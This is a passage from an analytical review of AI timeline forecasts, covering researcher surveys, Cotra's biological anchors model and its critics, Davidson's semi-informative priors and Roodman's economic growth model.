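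The difference was much smaller for nearer and more concrete events. Both groups expected machines to be able to drive trucks in 10 to 11 years. Their forecasts differed by about ten years for surgeons and by 64 years for FAOL. Respondents educated in Asia expected the automation of AI research later than those educated in Europe did, so they were not more optimistic about everything. Perhaps the groups agreed about what the technology could soon do but extrapolated differently into the distant future, for which there was little evidence.

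The pattern appeared again in later surveys. In the 2019 survey, the regression implies that people educated in Asia gave horizons about 38% shorter than those educated in North America (Zhang and colleagues reported 49%, apparently because of the same error). The same caveat about multiple tests applies. AI Impacts found a significant difference in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared people by where they lived instead, and did not find earlier dates among residents of Asia. Many of the Asian-educated researchers in the 2016 survey had moved elsewhere, so both results can be right. None of the surveys tested why people educated in different places gave different dates.

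Because of the regional difference, the combined date depends partly on who replies. Of the 2016 respondents who answered again in 2019, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer again. This may be why the returning group's HLMI date was already slightly later than the full sample's in 2016 (2062 compared with 2058 by the same method). It cannot explain why the group's date moved to 2076 in 2019, because the same people gave both sets of answers.

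The conference where people were recruited made a similarly large difference in the 2018 survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared people at the gathering on human-level AI in Prague with those at the two bigger conferences in Stockholm, adjusting for job, region and gender. For the four scenarios involving 90% or 99% of tasks, the Prague group's forecast horizons were 46% to 54% shorter. Their individual ranges, from the date they gave a 10% chance to the date they gave a 90% chance, were also roughly half as wide. This is probably because people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to go to a conference about it, rather than because attending changed their views. Since 45 of the 164 completed surveys came from the Prague meeting, recruiting only in Stockholm would probably have produced later dates.

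Citation counts did not predict researchers' forecast dates in the 2016, 2019 or 2023 surveys, and neither did seniority in 2016 or 2023. These surveys show no sign that the most experienced researchers held a distinct view that outsiders could follow. The comparison is limited, however, because the 2016 respondents had been in the field for less than nine years on average, and few can have worked through several cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment.

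In the 2018 survey, job, region, conference and gender together accounted for between 6% and 16% of the variation in people's median dates, leaving most of the disagreement unexplained. Two researchers with the same job, at the same conference, could easily be decades apart, and they may not have known it. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

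### Comparing these effects with the change over time

The table compares several of these differences with the changes between surveys. All dates are for a 50% chance of HLMI, or of FAOL where noted.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Difference in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI and FAOL, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| HLMI and FAOL, 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| First degree in Asia and in North America, 2016 | 2046 | 2090 | 44 |
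| Answers in years and in probabilities, 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 |
| Two ways of combining the same answers, 2016 | 2058 | 2061 | 3 |
| 2022 survey and 2016 survey | 2060 | 2061 | 1 |

The forecast date for HLMI changed by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer by about a century. The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which was still a smaller change than the difference between regions in 2016.

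Despite this, comparisons between years can still be useful. If a question draws answers that are twenty years too early in every survey, the error cancels out when one survey's result is subtracted from another's. So the surveys are better evidence about whether researchers changed their minds than about when HLMI will arrive. But even these comparisons require the mix of respondents to stay similar and the wording to affect people in the same way each time. Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, which suggests that the effect of wording may not always stay the same.

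### Pooling the answers

If HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, one can treat both sets of answers as evidence about a single date. Adamczewski did this with the 2023 data, using the more flexible curves described earlier and the median probability for each year. Switching from means to medians changed the result considerably.

| 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
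| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date that most people quoted. The pooled 80% date is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI and more than seven centuries earlier than the one for FAOL, because the pooled dates use medians instead of means. A minority gave FAOL almost no chance even after several centuries. Their answers lower the mean probability but have much less effect on the median once most people consider the event nearly certain. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, at a probability that few people gave, while the median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds.

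Adamczewski considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two people say 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person's estimate is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The method did not work on the raw survey data, because many of the fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that they pulled the combined forecast to the same extreme. It gave usable results only when Adamczewski capped the extreme answers. A cap at roughly 10% and 90% reproduced the survey team's own combined forecast, so the team's ordinary average in effect gives little weight to anything more extreme. This is defensible if very confident answers are mostly overconfident, but that is a strong assumption to make about people who had been asked for their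 10% and 90% dates.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the pooled forecast does not show. The middle half gave probabilities between 1% and 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends never reducing the survey to a single 50% date, and reporting the range from 2048 to 2103 if there is room for only one short statement.

This reanalysis covers only the 2023 answers, but pooling could also substantially lower the headline forecast from the 2022 survey, the last before ChatGPT. In that survey, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2060. The forecast for FAOL reached 10% in 2050 and 50% in 2164, so it was probably between 10% and 20% in 2060. As a rough estimate, giving the two questions equal weight puts the chance of full automation by 2060 at a little over 30%, rather than 50%.

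## The biological anchors report and its distribution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy commonly known as "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimates when somebody will first be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies, running in large numbers, would amount to TAI. She derives the date from a chain of estimates that readers can inspect and change, whereas surveys collect dates without showing how anyone reached them.

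Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, gives several reasons for focusing on computation. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and began to outperform other methods only when researchers got faster computers. Computation is also easy to measure, whereas ideas and data have no standard unit.

Cotra released the report as a draft in September 2020. In the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux", asked readers not to share the report's graphs, and said its conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

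### From a brain to a training run

Cotra starts from the human brain because the amount of computation it performs is enough for general intelligence. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate is that a computer would need about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second to match the brain, although the true figure could easily be a hundred times lower or more than ten times higher.

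The report then assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. In an informal comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, machines used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their biological counterparts. The 10^16 FLOP figure is per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model.

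Cotra next estimated the model's size in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Typical neural networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She chose a value of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second based on these ranges, which would give the model around 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

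The cost of training follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples the model must learn from. Cotra used results from existing networks to estimate α at about 0.8 and K at about 1,700, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to run, in subjective time, before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but it could take years for a skill whose results only show over a career. The training compute required is proportional to H, and Cotra considered any value from one second to several years plausible.

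The case for a long horizon rests on how slowly AI systems learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra argued that to transform the economy, a model would have to learn new skills about as fast as people do. Researchers seemed unlikely to write such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model to be a good learner, an approach called meta-learning. Animals evolved this ability over generations that lasted months or years, and each training example for a model might have to last as long as a generation.

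There are also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, rather than wait for the results. Long chains of reasoning can consist of short steps, and skills that a model learns on short problems may carry over to long ones. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI used a horizon of about two minutes to train a system that beat human players.

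Cotra divided the range into three "neural network" anchors instead of choosing between these views. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long-horizon anchor 12 days to 32 years. The medium anchor's central horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Multiplying the central values gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. The report's median is lower, about 3 × 10^34, because Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of central values. This difference is small compared with the differences between the anchors, which span a factor of ten trillion.

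### The other anchors and their weights

Three more anchors come from different readings of what it took to "train" a human brain.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation in one brain from birth to age 32. A billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP. AI systems need much more experience than people to learn the same thing, so Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27. This was close to what companies could already afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If spending slightly more could have produced a transformative model, some company would probably have done it. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted the range up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28.

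For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's computation and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but assumed only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the reasoning that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra was sceptical because this implied that training a model to learn new video games as fast as people do would have cost only about $2.25 million, compared with $200 million under the neural network assumptions. Several groups had worked on meta-learning, but nobody had built such a model.

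The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave a 10% chance that even this would be too little to develop TAI with the methods of 2020, and assumed that in that case nobody would develop it this century.

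Cotra presented the weights as judgements. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute estimate, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone else might say one third. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected human feedback and shorter sub-tasks to cut a horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but probably not by a factor of a million.

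### When training becomes affordable

In the report, three trends close the gap between the computation that training requires and the computation somebody can afford. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra assumed they would halve it every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit. Hardware also improves. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this amount doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 10^24. Spending on the most expensive training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows by 3% a year. Cotra based the 1% limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

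The medium-horizon anchor shows how these factors combine. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By then, better algorithms have reduced the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, which is still 13 million times more than $1 billion buys. By 2040, algorithms have reached their limit, a thousandfold reduction, and the requirement stays at 3 × 10^31. Spending reaches its limit of about $400 billion in 2042, assuming American output was $21 trillion in 2020. After that, only cheaper hardware and economic growth increase the amount of compute the largest budget can buy. By 2044, that budget buys 3 × 10^31 FLOP, enough for the training run.

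The table repeats this calculation for every anchor, using its median requirement.

| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Algorithms halve it every | Largest saving from algorithms | Affordable in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 |
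| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |
| None of these | 10% | More than any anchor | – | – | After 2100 |

(Epoch AI's guide gives the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

The years in the last column assume that each trend runs at a constant rate and then stops at its limit. In Cotra's model the trends slow down gradually as they approach their limits, so the dates come out later. The model also uses each anchor's whole distribution instead of its median. The probability that training is affordable by year y is

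P(y) = Σ wᵢ × Pr(Cᵢ ≤ Aᵢ(y) × B(y))

where wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Cᵢ is the uncertain amount of computation it requires with 2020 methods, Aᵢ(y) is the saving from algorithms by that year, and B(y) is the computation that the largest budget can buy. As the budget grows, it covers a larger share of each anchor's distribution. The curve can never rise above 90%, because none of the anchors covers the remaining 10%.

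### One curve with three medians

According to Epoch AI, the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and does not reach 90% this century. Cotra's own summary was about 15% by 2036, a median of about 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

The model's median of 2052 is for when training would become affordable, and TAI itself could arrive later or earlier. It could come later if developers lacked suitable data, if making the systems reliable took years, or if regulation or a catastrophe stopped research. It could come earlier if someone found a cheaper route, or if many specialised systems together transformed the economy before any single model could. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out in the middle of the distribution, and chose a round 2050 as her own median to avoid suggesting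 too much precision. She thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would have had time to find better methods. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a later comparison with forecasts from a tournament, also distinguishes the model's output, about 46% by 2050, from Cotra's personal median of 2050.

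The 2055 figure comes from Holden Karnofsky's summary for general readers, which gave rounded probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Near its median, the forecast's curve rises by about one and a half percentage points a year, so it is at roughly 54% in 2055, close to Karnofsky's "about 50%". The different median dates, such as 2050 and 2055, therefore describe the same forecast and don't reflect a revision.

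Cotra also varied the inputs to see how far a reasonable person could move the median. She found medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. The probability curve around each median is much wider than that range.

### What makes the curve wide

Most of the spread comes from the estimate of how much computation training would need with 2020 methods. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a February 2022 critique, notes that the distribution for this estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The horizon length accounts for nine of them across the three neural network anchors.

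Cotra illustrated the uncertainty about the horizon with a model that has to learn skills on every timescale from one second to 32 years. Training examples are assigned from the shortest timescale to the longest, with each timescale taking the same share of those that remain. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training compute differs by a factor of about 150,000 between the two cases, and in 2020 nobody had evidence that could distinguish them.

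Under the medium-horizon anchor, a tenfold gain takes 2.4 years while all three trends run at full speed, and about seven and a half years once algorithms and spending have reached their limits in the 2040s. An error of three orders of magnitude would therefore move an early date by about seven years and a late one by more than twenty, which helps explain the curve's long tail into the next century.

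The other inputs add almost no width to the distribution, because Cotra entered the trends in prices, spending and algorithms as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research later argued that this made the model overconfident. The February 2022 critique also disagreed with Cotra's estimates for these trends, and noted that she had spent much less time on them than on the anchors. The distribution could therefore be too narrow, particularly at its early end, even though it covers more than a century.

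The method of combining the anchors also affects the width of the distribution. David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes how a Bayesian would combine two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10^31 FLOP and another at 10^38, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. A mixture with equal weights is centred on 10^34.5, with a standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude. Treating the two as independent measurements of one number gives the same centre but a standard deviation of only 2.1.

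Cotra's mixture is the better choice if the anchors are rival theories, only one of which can be right. If one theory uses a child's upbringing as the comparison and another uses evolution, it doesn't make sense to average them and become more confident in a figure that neither supports. The three neural network anchors, however, differ only in horizon length, so they are more like parts of one wide estimate than rival theories.

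### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, published the best-known critique in December 2021. He argued that biological comparisons cannot be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive. In his view, brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is little guide to the amount a machine needs, which also depends on what its designers know. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, presents this critique alongside Cotra's report.

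Yudkowsky wrote part of the essay as an imaginary argument with the report's defenders. In a passage the review quotes, a defender points out that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 if used years earlier. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. The stable date shows that the method does not simply add 30 years to the present, but it does not show that the date is right, because a method with a constant bias would be just as stable.

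Yudkowsky also argued that 2050 was too late an estimate even if one accepted the anchors. Either the methods of 2020 would produce TAI sooner, or researchers would have three decades to find better methods and would probably succeed. This is a good reason to move the median earlier, but it does not show how much earlier, and Yudkowsky did not offer a competing calculation.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), published later that month, argues that most of the critique targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build TAI by training one enormous model, or that TAI would arrive as soon as they could afford to do so. Karnofsky called the method the biggest input into his own thinking about timelines, apart from trust in other people's views.

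In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay for sceptics, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but argued that the method still limits the range of sensible dates. In his view, training a huge model by trial and error is a crude and expensive way to build TAI. If even that becomes affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that TAI will take longer, since ingenuity can only make it cheaper.

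Karnofsky's defence gives a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that TAI will not arrive before 2100, provided that crude training works at all and that developers can find enough data for it. It does not support the low probabilities at the early end of the curve. An upper limit on the cost cannot show that TAI has only a 15% chance of arriving before 2036, because the true cost may be far below the limit. The defence therefore does not support people who used the report to argue that there was plenty of time.

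The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depends on the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. The figures above support this objection. If the price of computation stopped falling in 2025, only the lifetime and short-horizon medians would become affordable before 2100, and those two anchors have a combined weight of 25%. Alexander replied that every forecast takes some background trends for granted, and that it was still useful to work out what followed from this one. That is reasonable, but a reader who expects hardware progress to end soon should therefore give most of the curve little weight.

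Unlike Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected TAI much sooner, praised the report. In a comment on Cotra's announcement, he called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. He compared it to a climate model, and considered the alternatives no better than extrapolating from past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. Someone who thought that data rather than computation would hold AI back could reflect that in the model by raising the computation requirement and slowing the rate at which it fell.

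Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework with different inputs and got a median of about 2030. He thought that training would need much less computation than Cotra estimated and that the requirement might fall faster. In the simple calculation above, a requirement of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, halving every two years, becomes affordable in 2030. That is 100,000 times less than Cotra's medium-horizon median, but only about 30 times less than her short-horizon median. To reach his date within her framework, Kokotajlo therefore only needed to be fairly sure that short horizons were enough.

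Yudkowsky later criticized this flexibility. He argued that if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, people were choosing the date by intuition and then looking for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that they still played a central role. Both descriptions could be accurate. The model cannot settle a dispute about the horizon, but people can use it to see that the horizon is what they disagree about, which they could not learn by comparing their dates alone. Cotra had similarly written that differing intuitions about the horizon explained much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

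### Cotra's revision in August 2022

Two years after finishing the draft, and four months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra published new personal estimates. She now put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability for 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%.

Cotra attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations with other researchers rather than to new events. The biggest shift was that she required less of a system. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems would soon be able to do the rest. Writing and testing code gives quick feedback, so such a model might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made the short-horizon anchor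 more plausible.

She also gave more weight to feedback loops that the original model left out. Useful AI products bring in money for larger training runs, and they can speed up research before TAI arrives. Larger models had also kept improving, with no clear sign that the approach was failing, and progress on some tests had been surprisingly fast.

A few considerations favored a later date, but they did not outweigh the reasons for an earlier one. The 2020 report had overestimated how much computation a dollar could buy. DeepMind researchers had also found in 2022 that training data should grow in proportion to model size, rather than more slowly as Cotra had assumed, which raises the cost of training a very large model.

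The new curve is steep at first and then flattens. It implies a 23% chance that TAI will arrive in the four years after 2036 if it has not arrived by then, but only a 20% chance in the ten years after 2040 if it has still not arrived. This pattern makes sense if spending cannot keep growing rapidly for long and if failure by 2040 would suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. Cotra was therefore forecasting a period of unusually high probability in the 2030s, which is not apparent from the single date of 2040.

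### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander tries to explain why a model that got so much right gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He credits Cotra with expecting progress to come from more computation and with treating better algorithms as a multiplier on it. Her assumptions about spending and hardware prices were also fairly close to what happened.

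The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's figures amount to an improvement of about 30% a year, while Alexander puts the actual rate at about 200%, which means that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, such as matching an old image classifier, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model,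 and that some readers would reasonably choose a faster rate.

The evidence for these figures comes from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson had added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year, while the models implied about 3.6-fold. Part of the difference came from longer training runs, which neither model included. With the measured rates, Davidson's model forecasts AGI in 2030.

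Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. That is true only if the correction covers both the slow rate she assumed and her limit on the total saving from better algorithms, which was a factor of 1,000 by 2100. In the simple calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, a threefold improvement every year reaches that limit by 2026, but training still becomes affordable only in 2044, when budgets have grown enough. Without the limit, the date is 2032. The limit therefore mattered as much as the slow rate, although it has received less attention.

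Alexander also argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the very high and very low ones cancel out and the median barely moves if only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days remains. He is less convincing on which horizon turned out to be right. He concludes that a horizon of seconds is ruled out because the evaluation group METR found AI systems in early 2026 completing tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. But METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system has to run in training before it gets useful feedback. A model could learn from short examples and then do long tasks, which is one way Cotra thought the short-horizon anchor might prove correct.

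Alexander gives each side of the older dispute some credit. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, and progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had been right that 2050 was too late, because existing methods succeeded early. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

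One could reply that Alexander tests the forecast against AGI, whereas Cotra was forecasting TAI, which she defined as requiring a tenfold rise in economic growth. That rise has not happened. Even if machines can do all the thinking, factories, laboratories and power stations take time to build. TAI in this sense could therefore still arrive close to 2050, which would make the original median about right.

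The reply is partly persuasive, because a system can match people at most office work without multiplying economic growth by ten. However, slow adoption cannot explain a delay of decades, because Cotra's definition excludes it. The delay would have to come from physical limits on growth, or from important abilities that AI systems still lacked. A correct date also would not show that the calculation behind it was right. If algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of 30%, training should become affordable long before 2052.

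## Other models and the odds that funders published

Cotra's forecast depends on how much computation a transformative model would need, which nobody could measure in 2020. Her colleague Tom Davidson tried to do without that estimate in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year how many people were working on AI, how much computation they were using, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

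A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point that people could revise using what they knew about AI itself.

### Forecasting from 64 years without success

Suppose that every year of research has the same chance of producing AGI, but nobody knows what that chance is. Let p be the chance that seemed right for the very first year. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

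1 / (1/p + n)

The formula treats the initial belief as a record of imaginary attempts, with one success in 1/p tries, and adds each real year to the record as another failure. The chance of success at some point in the next k years is then

k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300, and he counted 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020. The chance for the next year is therefore 1/364, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

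The mathematician Laplace had earlier proposed the same formula with p = 1/2 for events about which one knows nothing. This value gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious project. The table shows how the choice of p affects the result.

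| First-year chance | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure greatly lower an estimate that began at 1/2, but they hardly change one that began at 1/1,000, because success was never likely so soon at those odds. The common argument that researchers will probably not succeed soon because they have been trying for a long time is therefore weaker than it sounds. It is a good reason to doubt very high probabilities, but a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 requires either other evidence or an initial belief that AGI would probably take many centuries.

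The result then depends on p, for which Davidson had little data. He compared AGI with four kinds of achievement and thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. A cautious reading gave a 25% chance of success within a century (p = 1/300), and an optimistic one gave 50% within 50 years (p = 1/50). Well-known mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought any p from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

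A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's method avoids part of this problem because he chose p so that the total chance over several decades looked reasonable, which makes the result nearly the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The deeper problem remains that nobody has a good way to judge that total.

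Another weakness of the simple model is its constant yearly chance, since AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 2020. Davidson tried versions in which researchers had to complete ten steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's, because they make no assumption about how many steps remain. Someone who believes that several hard steps remain should estimate a lower chance, but Davidson had deliberately set aside that kind of evidence about AI.

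### Counting researchers and computation

Years are a crude measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. He took the normal growth of research effort to be 4.3% a year, the American average from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At those rates, a year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failed years become about 159 and the 16 years to come become about 40, so the formula gives 40/498, or 8%.

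Faster growth raises the figure only up to a limit, because it adds to the past failures as well as the future chances. If the growth rate is the same before and after 2020, the result cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%.

The third version counts 1% increases in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Davidson relied on the same OpenAI paper on image classifiers as Cotra, and judged from it that one doubling of research effort was equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He assumed that a dollar would buy a hundred times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the most expensive training run that year cost $100 million, and at 13% if it cost $100 billion.

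His central estimate for this version was higher, at 15%, mostly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date. If AGI was out of reach until around 2000, when computers as powerful as a brain became affordable, the failures of earlier decades are no evidence about later attempts.

Davidson combined the three versions by giving each a weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI before 2020. This gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. With less favourable inputs the probability was 1%, and with more favourable ones it was 18%. His central estimate rises to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

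Counting research effort affects the near-term odds much more than the long-term ones. With calendar years alone, the formula gives 10% by 2060 and 18% by 2100, close to the combined figures. Davidson assumed that the number of researchers and the computation they used would grow more slowly after 2036, so most of the extra trials come before that year.

He also trusted the near-term figures least. The framework does not account for how clearly far the systems of 2020 were from AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive before 2025 lowers the central figure for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The framework also leaves out evidence of rapid progress, which would raise the figure.

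### What economic history suggests

David Roodman, a reviewer of Cotra's draft, built a model that used no information about AI. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, a period in which the economy grew faster as it became larger. A larger economy can support more people and more invention, and a new idea can make everybody more productive. If workers, machines, skills and technology all double, output quadruples, because twice as many inputs each produce twice as much. The extra output then makes growth even faster.

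A curve of this kind, if extended, reaches infinity on a definite date. The median date in Roodman's model is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He read the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either boom or collapse, not as a literal forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had used similar mathematics to predict, apparently as a joke, an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half. World output has also grown more slowly since 1990 than Roodman's model would predict from earlier history.

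Karnofsky later summarised this work as implying explosive growth by 2043 to 2065. The 2043 date comes from *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, in which Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by that year, a few years before the median date for infinite output. Roodman considered AI the most plausible route to such growth, but his dates are not forecasts of AI.

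In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether growth above 30% a year was plausible before 2100. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which seems to be evidence against it. But in earlier times, extra output led to more people, and their ideas raised output further. This feedback weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI could replace human workers, extra output could pay for more AI, and the feedback might return.

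Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss TAI this century. He gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing explosive growth by 2100, and he put the chance that growth would slow until the world economy took about 50 years to double at 25% or more. These minimums are so loose that the report is more useful for answering economists who rule out TAI than for forecasting when it will arrive.

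### How Epoch AI weighed the models

In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review of the main forecasts. Its staff rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and used the average ratings as weights. Epoch interpolated some of the dates itself.

| Model | What it extrapolates | 10% date | 50% date | Chance by 2100 | Weight |
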